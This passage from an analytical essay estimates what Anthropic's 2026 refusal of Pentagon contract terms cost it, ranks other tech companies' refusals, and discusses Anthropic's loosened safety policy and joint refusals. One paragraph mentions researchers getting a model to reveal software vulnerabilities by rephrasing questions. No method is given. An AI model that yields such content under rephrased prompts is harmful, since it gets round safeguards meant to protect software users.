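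Dozens of scientists and researchers from OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, telling Lin that current AI systems cannot "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". Their support may help Anthropic recruit, since it would like to hire people like them, but there is no count of employees who joined or stayed because of the refusal.

Microsoft asked Lin to temporarily block the government's measures. It had commercial reasons, as an Anthropic shareholder and a large supplier of software to the Pentagon. It warned that removing Anthropic's products would be expensive for contractors and could delay the department's IT purchases.

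### The federal ban and the military's new suppliers

Federal agencies began obeying Trump's order within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform. The personnel office blocked access, and the health department began disabling its version. The State Department told staff in internal messages to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and remove it as a subcontractor. Over the following week, the Treasury removed Claude from its systems, Homeland Security set up network blocks, and the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal issued stop-work orders.

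Anthropic's direct sales to most of these agencies were small because it had offered them Claude for $1 in 2025, hoping to turn that access into paid contracts later. The injunction lifted the ban after four weeks, but agencies can still lawfully choose another supplier, and some officials may prefer to because of the president's post.

Military work moved away from Claude more steadily. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider, according to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). The department did not explain how it had counted, and it had a reason to make the move sound easy. If the figure is roughly right, Anthropic has lost most of its head start on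 classified networks. Offices that have rebuilt their tools around another model would have to pay to switch back, even if Anthropic won in court.

A message that Amodei sent to employees on February 27 may have slightly worsened Anthropic's political position. He called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and suggested that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. The Information published the message on March 4, the same day Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Amodei later apologized for the message's tone. Its publication can't have caused the designation, which Hegseth had signed the day before, but it may have made a settlement harder.

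Officials kept attacking the company. Michael publicly criticized Amodei in April, and in June Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever". In November the government was still defending the remaining designation, in a case that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed as ongoing.

Other parts of the government were more willing to work with Anthropic. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed using Mythos, the model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, in talks that Lin's order describes as "productive and constructive." Around that time, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so one part of the department was apparently using an Anthropic model while its head was calling the company a security risk. These contacts may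 not have earned Anthropic much money, since it provided some of its security work to national security customers for free.

### The June export controls

The Commerce Department's June 12 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did more visible damage to Anthropic's business, because it kept Fable 5 from every customer for 19 days. If the Pentagon dispute caused the order, the order's cost is part of what the dispute cost Anthropic.

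Some evidence suggests that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Two days after the order, Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the next day the department announced its progress in replacing Claude. The order was also a severe response to what may have been an ordinary problem. Amazon's researchers had reportedly gotten Fable 5 to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing their questions. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without the rephrasing. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability to find vulnerabilities a normal feature of models that write secure code. Chris Wysopal, one of the signatories, said the usual remedy was to tell the company and let it fix the problem.

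The evidence that the two events were separate is stronger. A different department issued the order, using different powers, in response to a new model with unusual abilities. The complaint came from Amazon, which had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, although it also sells competing models. By then the White House had been discussing cooperation over Mythos for two months. The government also began relaxing the order after two weeks, which would be odd if the aim were to punish Anthropic. Officials who already distrusted Anthropic may have acted faster and more harshly than they would have against another company, but no public document shows that the dispute led to the order.

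The immediate loss was probably modest. Anthropic had been including its most expensive new model in paid subscriptions for the first two weeks, after which users would have to pay extra. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* points out that the government's order interrupted this offer, in effect shortening a period when Anthropic was subsidizing its subscribers. Customers could also fall back on older Claude models. Anthropic's revenue averaged $127 million a day that quarter, so if the order reduced sales by 5% for 19 days, it cost the company about $120 million.

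In the longer term, customers may spread their spending across several suppliers to reduce their risk. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank told clients that businesses "can't rely on something that could be switched off". But Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, also quoted by Axios, expects buyers to worry about future models from OpenAI and Google as well. American developers may therefore all lose business to Chinese open models, which no government can switch off, without Anthropic losing any to its closest competitors.

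### Adding up the net cost

The estimates below cover March to December 2026. For the refused Pentagon sales, the high figure is ten months of the $150 million a year that Ramasamy expected to lose. The low figure is about half that, because some of the contracts he expected might never have been signed.

If Anthropic lost all of its expected public-sector revenue, ten months at $500 million a year would come to $417 million. Subtracting the Pentagon sales leaves about $290 million, which is the high estimate for other government business. The low estimate is a quarter of that, on the assumption that the injunction saved the rest. For commercial customers, the low estimate is the $5 million contract cut that Anthropic reported under oath. The high estimate adds the $180 million of disrupted negotiations and the $15 million paused contract, on the assumption that none of those customers ever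 signed.

Both cases subtract 48 cents in compute costs for every dollar of lost sales, which was the average ratio in the second quarter. The low case also assumes that the dispute brought in 500,000 new subscribers who paid $20 a month for ten months, worth about $50 million after compute costs. The high case assumes it brought in no new subscribers.

The high total is about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year, but the true loss could be higher because the total leaves out companies that chose a competitor without telling Anthropic why. If the dispute prevented just 1% of sales in the second and third quarters, Anthropic lost another $285 million in revenue, or about $150 million after subtracting compute costs. The total also only counts losses through December, although Anthropic may be losing military contracts for years.

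| Item | Low net cost | High net cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon sales refused | $60 million (estimated) | $125 million (estimated) |
| Other government sales lost through retaliation | $70 million (estimated) | $290 million (estimated) |
| Commercial sales lost through retaliation | $5 million (measured) | $200 million (estimated) |
| Compute saved | −$65 million (estimated) | −$295 million (estimated) |
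| Profit from new subscribers | −$50 million (estimated) | $0 (estimated) |
| Customers who left or stayed away without explanation | Unknown | Unknown |
| Legal fees and management time | Unknown | Unknown |
| Benefit from recruiting and keeping staff | Unknown | Unknown |
| Military contracts lost after 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Total, leaving out the unknown items** | **$20 million (estimated)** | **$320 million (estimated)** |
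| June export controls, only if the dispute caused them | $0 (estimated) | $60 million after compute (estimated) |

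## Which refusals were costly and what they show

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon cost it an estimated $20 million to $320 million in 2026, and its rule against Chinese-controlled companies may have cost as much. Other developers, except possibly Google, gave up far less by restricting uses or refusing customers. The table ranks the main refusals by estimated net cost, highest first.

| Refusal | Revenue refused | Share of company revenue | Retaliation | Offsetting gain | Was the cost foreseeable? | Did the restriction survive? | Who took the business |
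|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, 2026 | $60 million to $125 million in ten months | 0.2% to 0.4% | Federal ban and designation; $75 million to $490 million in lost sales | New subscribers; support from researchers | Yes, Hegseth threatened it | Yes | OpenAI, Google, xAI |
| Anthropic: Chinese-controlled companies, 2025 | $100 million to $300 million a year at first | 2% to 6% | None known | Less copying; lower legal risk | Yes | Yes | OpenAI, Google, Chinese developers |
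| Google: Project Maven, 2018 | $10 million a year; $125 million to $250 million if forecasts were right | 0.01%; later 0.1% to 0.2% | Criticism, but no known loss | Fewer resignations | Partly | No, Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 | Palantir |
| Anthropic: police contractors, 2025 | Perhaps $19 million a year | 0.4% | Hostility in the White House | Almost no publicity | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
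| Google: drone swarm contest, 2026 | A chance at part of $100 million | Under 0.03% | None known | Perhaps avoided a staff revolt | Yes | Not a standing restriction | Other contestants |
| Microsoft: Unit 8200, 2025 | $2 million a year for storage | Under 0.001% | Could lose $21 million a year of other work | Calmer staff and investors; lower legal risk | Partly | Yes | Reportedly Amazon |
| OpenAI: ban on military use, until 2024 | Under $5.5 million a year | Under 1% | None | Reputation | Hardly | No | Microsoft, reselling OpenAI's models |
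| Amazon, IBM and Microsoft: facial recognition, 2020 | About $1.5 million a year for Amazon; none for Microsoft; IBM's unknown | Under 0.01% of Amazon's cloud revenue | None | Good publicity during the protests | Yes | Yes, but IBM later sold a system to Britain | Clearview AI and others |
| Google: JEDI bid, 2018 | None in the end | 0% | None | Saved the cost of bidding | Yes | No, Google joined the successor contract | Microsoft, until the Pentagon cancelled it |
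| Meta: ban on military use of Llama, until 2024 | None, since Llama is free | 0% | None | Little | Yes | Only outside the US and its closest allies | Nobody |

The two most costly refusals, Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies and its dispute with the Pentagon, could change places. If Chinese-controlled companies would have brought in 2% of Anthropic's revenue, the low end of the estimates, excluding them lost Anthropic $664 million of sales in the first nine months of 2026. After compute costs, the loss was $345 million, slightly more than the high estimate for the Pentagon dispute. But the exclusion also made Claude harder to copy, and some excluded customers kept buying through resellers, so the net cost could be close to zero.

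Google's withdrawal from Maven is the hardest to rank. If the sales forecast was right and the unhappy engineers would have stayed anyway, Google gave up tens of millions of dollars in profit a year. If several hundred engineers would have quit in protest, leaving Maven saved it money. Most of the sums further down the table are so small that their order hardly matters.

A refusal is good evidence of commitment only if the company expected it to cost more than an uncommitted company would gain from refusing. None of the seven refusals by other companies clearly meets this test. Google's exit from the drone contest comes closest because it was private, but a shortage of engineers would also explain it.

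Whether Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon passes the test depends on how seriously the company took Hegseth's threat. Suppose Amodei saw a one-in-five chance of losing $2 billion in sales, roughly the loss his chief financial officer soon described in court. After compute costs, that is an expected loss of $208 million, plus $65 million from the refused Pentagon sales. A new subscriber who pays $20 a month for ten months brings in about $104 after compute costs, so Anthropic would have needed 2.6 million of them to break even. It could hardly have counted on that many, especially since much of the rush to Claude came after OpenAI signed its own deal. But if Amodei put the chance at one in fifty, 825,000 subscribers would have been enough, and an uncommitted company might have taken the risk for the publicity.

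### Why Anthropic might have refused

Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* reports that Pentagon officials believed Amodei was virtue signaling to Anthropic employees who were upset about the military's use of Claude in Venezuela, and to engineers at rival companies who might share their concerns. The officials felt that if he had only wanted to walk away, he should have done it more quietly.

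Marketers saw the refusal as a brand strategy. ContentGrip's *Anthropic’s refusal strategy* argues that as AI models become harder to tell apart, a developer can stand out by announcing what it will not do, and that buyers believe the announcement because it costs the company something. On this view, the lost contract was advertising. The timing of Anthropic's growth fits this account. According to data from the corporate card company Ramp, cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time that April. But many of those businesses were probably buying Claude Code, whatever they thought of the dispute.

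Anthropic's behavior before the publicity is the best evidence against the brand explanation. Its military terms had contained the same two restrictions for about two years, and it defended them in private talks in the fall of 2025. That September, it also turned down police contractors over surveillance without announcing it. A company that wanted to advertise its principles would have had reason to publicize these decisions.

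However, Anthropic was also giving up restrictions in private. Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* notes that the company appeared to allow the Pentagon more than its written policy did. The two restrictions it kept, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, were easy to explain to the public, so keeping them doesn't show whether Anthropic was protecting its image or thought these were the worst uses on the list.

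Amodei may also have wanted to keep his staff. SGNL Intelligence's *The Anthropic Paradox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's vice president of post-training research moved to Anthropic around the time of the dispute, but one hire is weak evidence. Staff pressure can't be the whole explanation, because employees were also upset about the Venezuela operation, yet Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

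The staff explanation also involves conviction, because if employees would have resigned over the clause, some people at Anthropic cared enough about it to give up their jobs. Whether the conviction was the staff's or the company's matters mainly for predicting what the company will do next. A restriction that depends on employees may last only as long as they are hard to replace. Google dropped its weapons pledge after its workers had lost much of their influence.

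Fear of blame explains part of the refusal. The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* quotes Amodei's argument that some uses are "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". A company with no moral objection to autonomous weapons might still not want to be blamed for one that killed the wrong people. Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* warns that the public blames companies that enable harm as well as those who commit it, citing Facebook's role in the ethnic cleansing in Myanmar.

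But this explanation doesn't fit the surveillance ban, because Amodei worried that AI would be good at assembling people's personal data. It also fits poorly with the military work Anthropic accepted, since Claude helped identify targets in Iran, where a mistake could have embarrassed the company almost as badly. American law already protects military suppliers from many lawsuits over products that follow government specifications.

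Political positioning is a poor explanation for the Pentagon refusal, since Anthropic immediately lost its standing with the administration. It explains the China rule much better. But in the same month as that rule, Anthropic refused the police contractors an exception and angered the White House. A company that mainly wanted official favor would have adopted the China rule and also granted the exception.

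Anthropic might also have been bargaining. It had the only leading model on classified networks, it said it had a "strong preference" to keep serving the military, and it may have expected the Pentagon to back down. That expectation was reasonable in January but much less so by February 26, because Hegseth had set a deadline and xAI had already agreed to supply its model without restrictions.

Defenders of Anthropic can therefore say that a company that was only posing would have settled once the threats became explicit. The Pentagon might well have accepted the kind of wording it agreed to with OpenAI on February 27, and Anthropic could then have claimed victory and kept the money.

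This is a good argument, but the ultimatum also made giving in more damaging. After weeks of press coverage, the employees and customers Anthropic wanted to impress would have seen a retreat as surrender, so B rose along with c. Anthropic also thought the designation was illegal and may have expected the courts to remove it quickly. Its conduct over the next month is more convincing evidence. By March 4 the retaliation had begun and the Pentagon was still willing to sign a contract, but Anthropic did not drop its restrictions to end the dispute. After Lin's injunction on March 26, holding out cost Anthropic much less and was therefore less informative.

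The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's leaders sincerely objected to both uses, and that loyal staff and favorable publicity made it easier to act on the objection. The draft contracts that Amodei and Michael exchanged would be better evidence than any public statement. If Anthropic offered to weaken the surveillance ban in private while defending it in public, the skeptics would be largely right.

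The quiet refusal of the police contractors supports the same conclusion, but the China rule is weaker evidence.

### The safety policy Anthropic loosened the same week

On February 24, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its policy for managing catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. Version 3.0 dropped the company's earlier commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which had implied that it would pause if they did not. Anthropic's firmness on surveillance and weapons therefore did not predict firmness on everything else.

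The Pentagon probably did not cause the change. Duffy and Eadicicco of CNN cite a source who said the new policy was unrelated to the Pentagon, and rewriting such a document takes longer than a few days. None of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave involves military contracts. It said that it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act on safety, and that one company might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Abandons Core Safety Pledge as Pentagon Ultimatum Looms* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as doubting that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

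The retreat was smaller than headlines suggested. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency". By the second, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The new policy also keeps every existing safeguard and requires a public report on risks every three to six months. But Anthropic's strongest security standard, which is meant to stop governments from stealing its models, is now a recommendation for the whole industry rather than one of the company's own commitments.

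Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and came to prefer an honest policy to one it would not follow. They also say the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it triggered expensive safeguards. But they criticize Anthropic for letting people believe its promise to pause was firmer than it was. Anthropic can still pause without having promised to, but going ahead would now hurt its reputation less.

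In *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, Andrei Savine argues that Anthropic applied a double standard when it weakened its safety policy but refused the Pentagon contract. He says it justified weakening the policy by saying that less careful developers would take the lead if it stopped. By that logic, he argues, it should have accepted the contract, because OpenAI took it within hours. In his view, the company gave up restraint that was commercially unsustainable and kept the restraint its reputation required.

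Anthropic can answer part of this. A developer can avoid complicity in mass surveillance by refusing to help with it, whatever its competitors do. Catastrophic risk, however, depends on what all developers do, so a pause by one company might not reduce it. This answer is weaker for weapons, because Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was that current models are unreliable, and a competitor's unreliable model would be just as dangerous.

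Cost explains the difference at least as well. By refusing the clause, Anthropic risked about $150 million a year in Pentagon sales, plus any retaliation. Its run-rate revenue was then $14 billion, so a pause that let competitors take 10% of its business would have lost it $1.4 billion a year, over nine times as much as the Pentagon sales. A company could therefore keep only the cheaper promise even if it cared more about catastrophe than about surveillance.

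Indifference to catastrophe is unlikely to explain why Amodei, at least, has not paused unilaterally. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anyone who believes that has a strong reason to pause if pausing would help, so he must have thought that a unilateral pause would achieve too little or sacrifice too much. The Pentagon refusal doesn't show whether he was right.

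Other companies' records also give reason to be cautious about generalizing from one promise to another. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 companies scored zero on that promise. The same companies tended to do well across the promises, with Anthropic among the top six overall, so a company's record on some promises gives some indication of its record on the others. But the researchers counted only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and some may have kept their security measures secret.

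Anthropic's principles do not automatically apply to all its products. In January 2026 it published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have, including a willingness to refuse orders that would help someone seize power illegitimately. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) points out that the document covers only general-access models, and that Anthropic had said it would not necessarily train its military models on it. The restrictions at issue in the Pentagon dispute were in the contract.

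The refusal is therefore evidence that Anthropic will hold to a specific restriction when it can do so alone and the cost is a small share of its revenue. It justifies modestly more confidence that the company will keep similar promises. It is little evidence that Anthropic would keep a promise if doing so could mean losing its place among the leading developers, and keeping promises of that kind may matter most for catastrophic risk.

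### What a refusal prevents

A refusal can show a lot about a company even if it prevents nothing. If there is a 90% chance that a competitor will supply an equally good product, refusing has only a 10% chance of stopping the use. But a refusal can show more about the company when a competitor is ready to replace it. A company that cared only about the outcome would have little reason to give up the sale, so one that refuses anyway must care about its own part in the harm or about its reputation.

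The Pentagon refusal did not stop any known use at the time. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* notes that Anthropic was not objecting to anything the military was then doing with Claude. Internet Governance Project's *What everyone is missing about Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) reports that the military used Claude in its attack on Iran less than 24 hours after Trump announced his ban. Abiri adds that Claude remained the main AI tool of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, because it was too embedded in classified systems to remove quickly. Staff used it through Palantir's Maven platform to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. As far as outsiders know, none of this broke either of Anthropic's two restrictions.

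The refusal could still delay a future use. ASIS International expected the Pentagon to need at least three months to remove Claude, so a surveillance program that depended on it might have lost a few months. The police contractors may have lost more time, because in some cases Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for their work. Refusing their requests may therefore have prevented more surveillance than refusing the Pentagon's, though it is less well known.

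Anthropic probably had more effect by influencing OpenAI's contract. Customers and employees learned from Anthropic's public refusal what to look for in military agreements, and OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms after they complained. A quiet exit, which the Pentagon officials would have preferred, would not have created this pressure. But Google later signed terms that appear to contain weaker protections, so the effect either did not last or did not spread.

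### Refusing together

A few days before the deadline, Just Security argued that if one developer's refusal only moves the business to another, all of them could refuse at once. Because there are only a few leading AI models, developers have leverage if they act together. If they undercut each other, every powerful customer learns that pressure works. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy complains that industry leaders stayed silent.

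Developers had a financial reason to sign. Suppose a contract is worth $100 million to whichever developer signs it, and each developer would give up $60 million to prevent the use. If the others all refuse, a developer that signs comes out $40 million ahead, so an agreement to refuse collapses. If angry customers and departing staff would cost the signer $50 million, signing is worth only $50 million, less than the $60 million it would give up to prevent the use, so it refuses. But a developer that places no value on preventing the use still gains $50 million by signing. Once it signs, the others can no longer prevent the use and lose their main reason to refuse. xAI signed before Anthropic's deadline had passed.

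Open models make it even harder for developers to refuse a use jointly. The military can download OpenAI's open-weight models or Llama, which Meta now allows it to use, and run them without asking anyone. These models are weaker than the best commercial ones, but analyzing location records may not require the best model.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. In the United States, competitors who agree not to serve a customer may be organizing an illegal boycott. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take new court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. AI developers could argue that they wanted limits on surveillance and not higher prices, but they would face a serious legal risk from a hostile government. They would be safer adopting similar restrictions independently.

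Joint refusal also weakens Anthropic's best answer to the charge that it wanted a veto over the military, which is that the Pentagon was free to buy from another company. If every capable developer refused, the Pentagon would have no other supplier, and a few chief executives would be deciding what an elected government may do. That might be justified for mass surveillance of citizens, which damages the democracy that gives the government its authority. It is much harder to justify for weapons, where voters can more easily hold officials to account.

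A law would avoid most of these problems. Congress could forbid the military to use AI for mass domestic surveillance, whoever built the model. No developer would then lose business by respecting the limit, and voters could change it later. Abiri concludes that only public institutions can settle such questions. Williams and Freund similarly argue, about catastrophic risk, that if Anthropic cannot afford to keep its safety promises on its own, it should push harder for rules that bind everyone.
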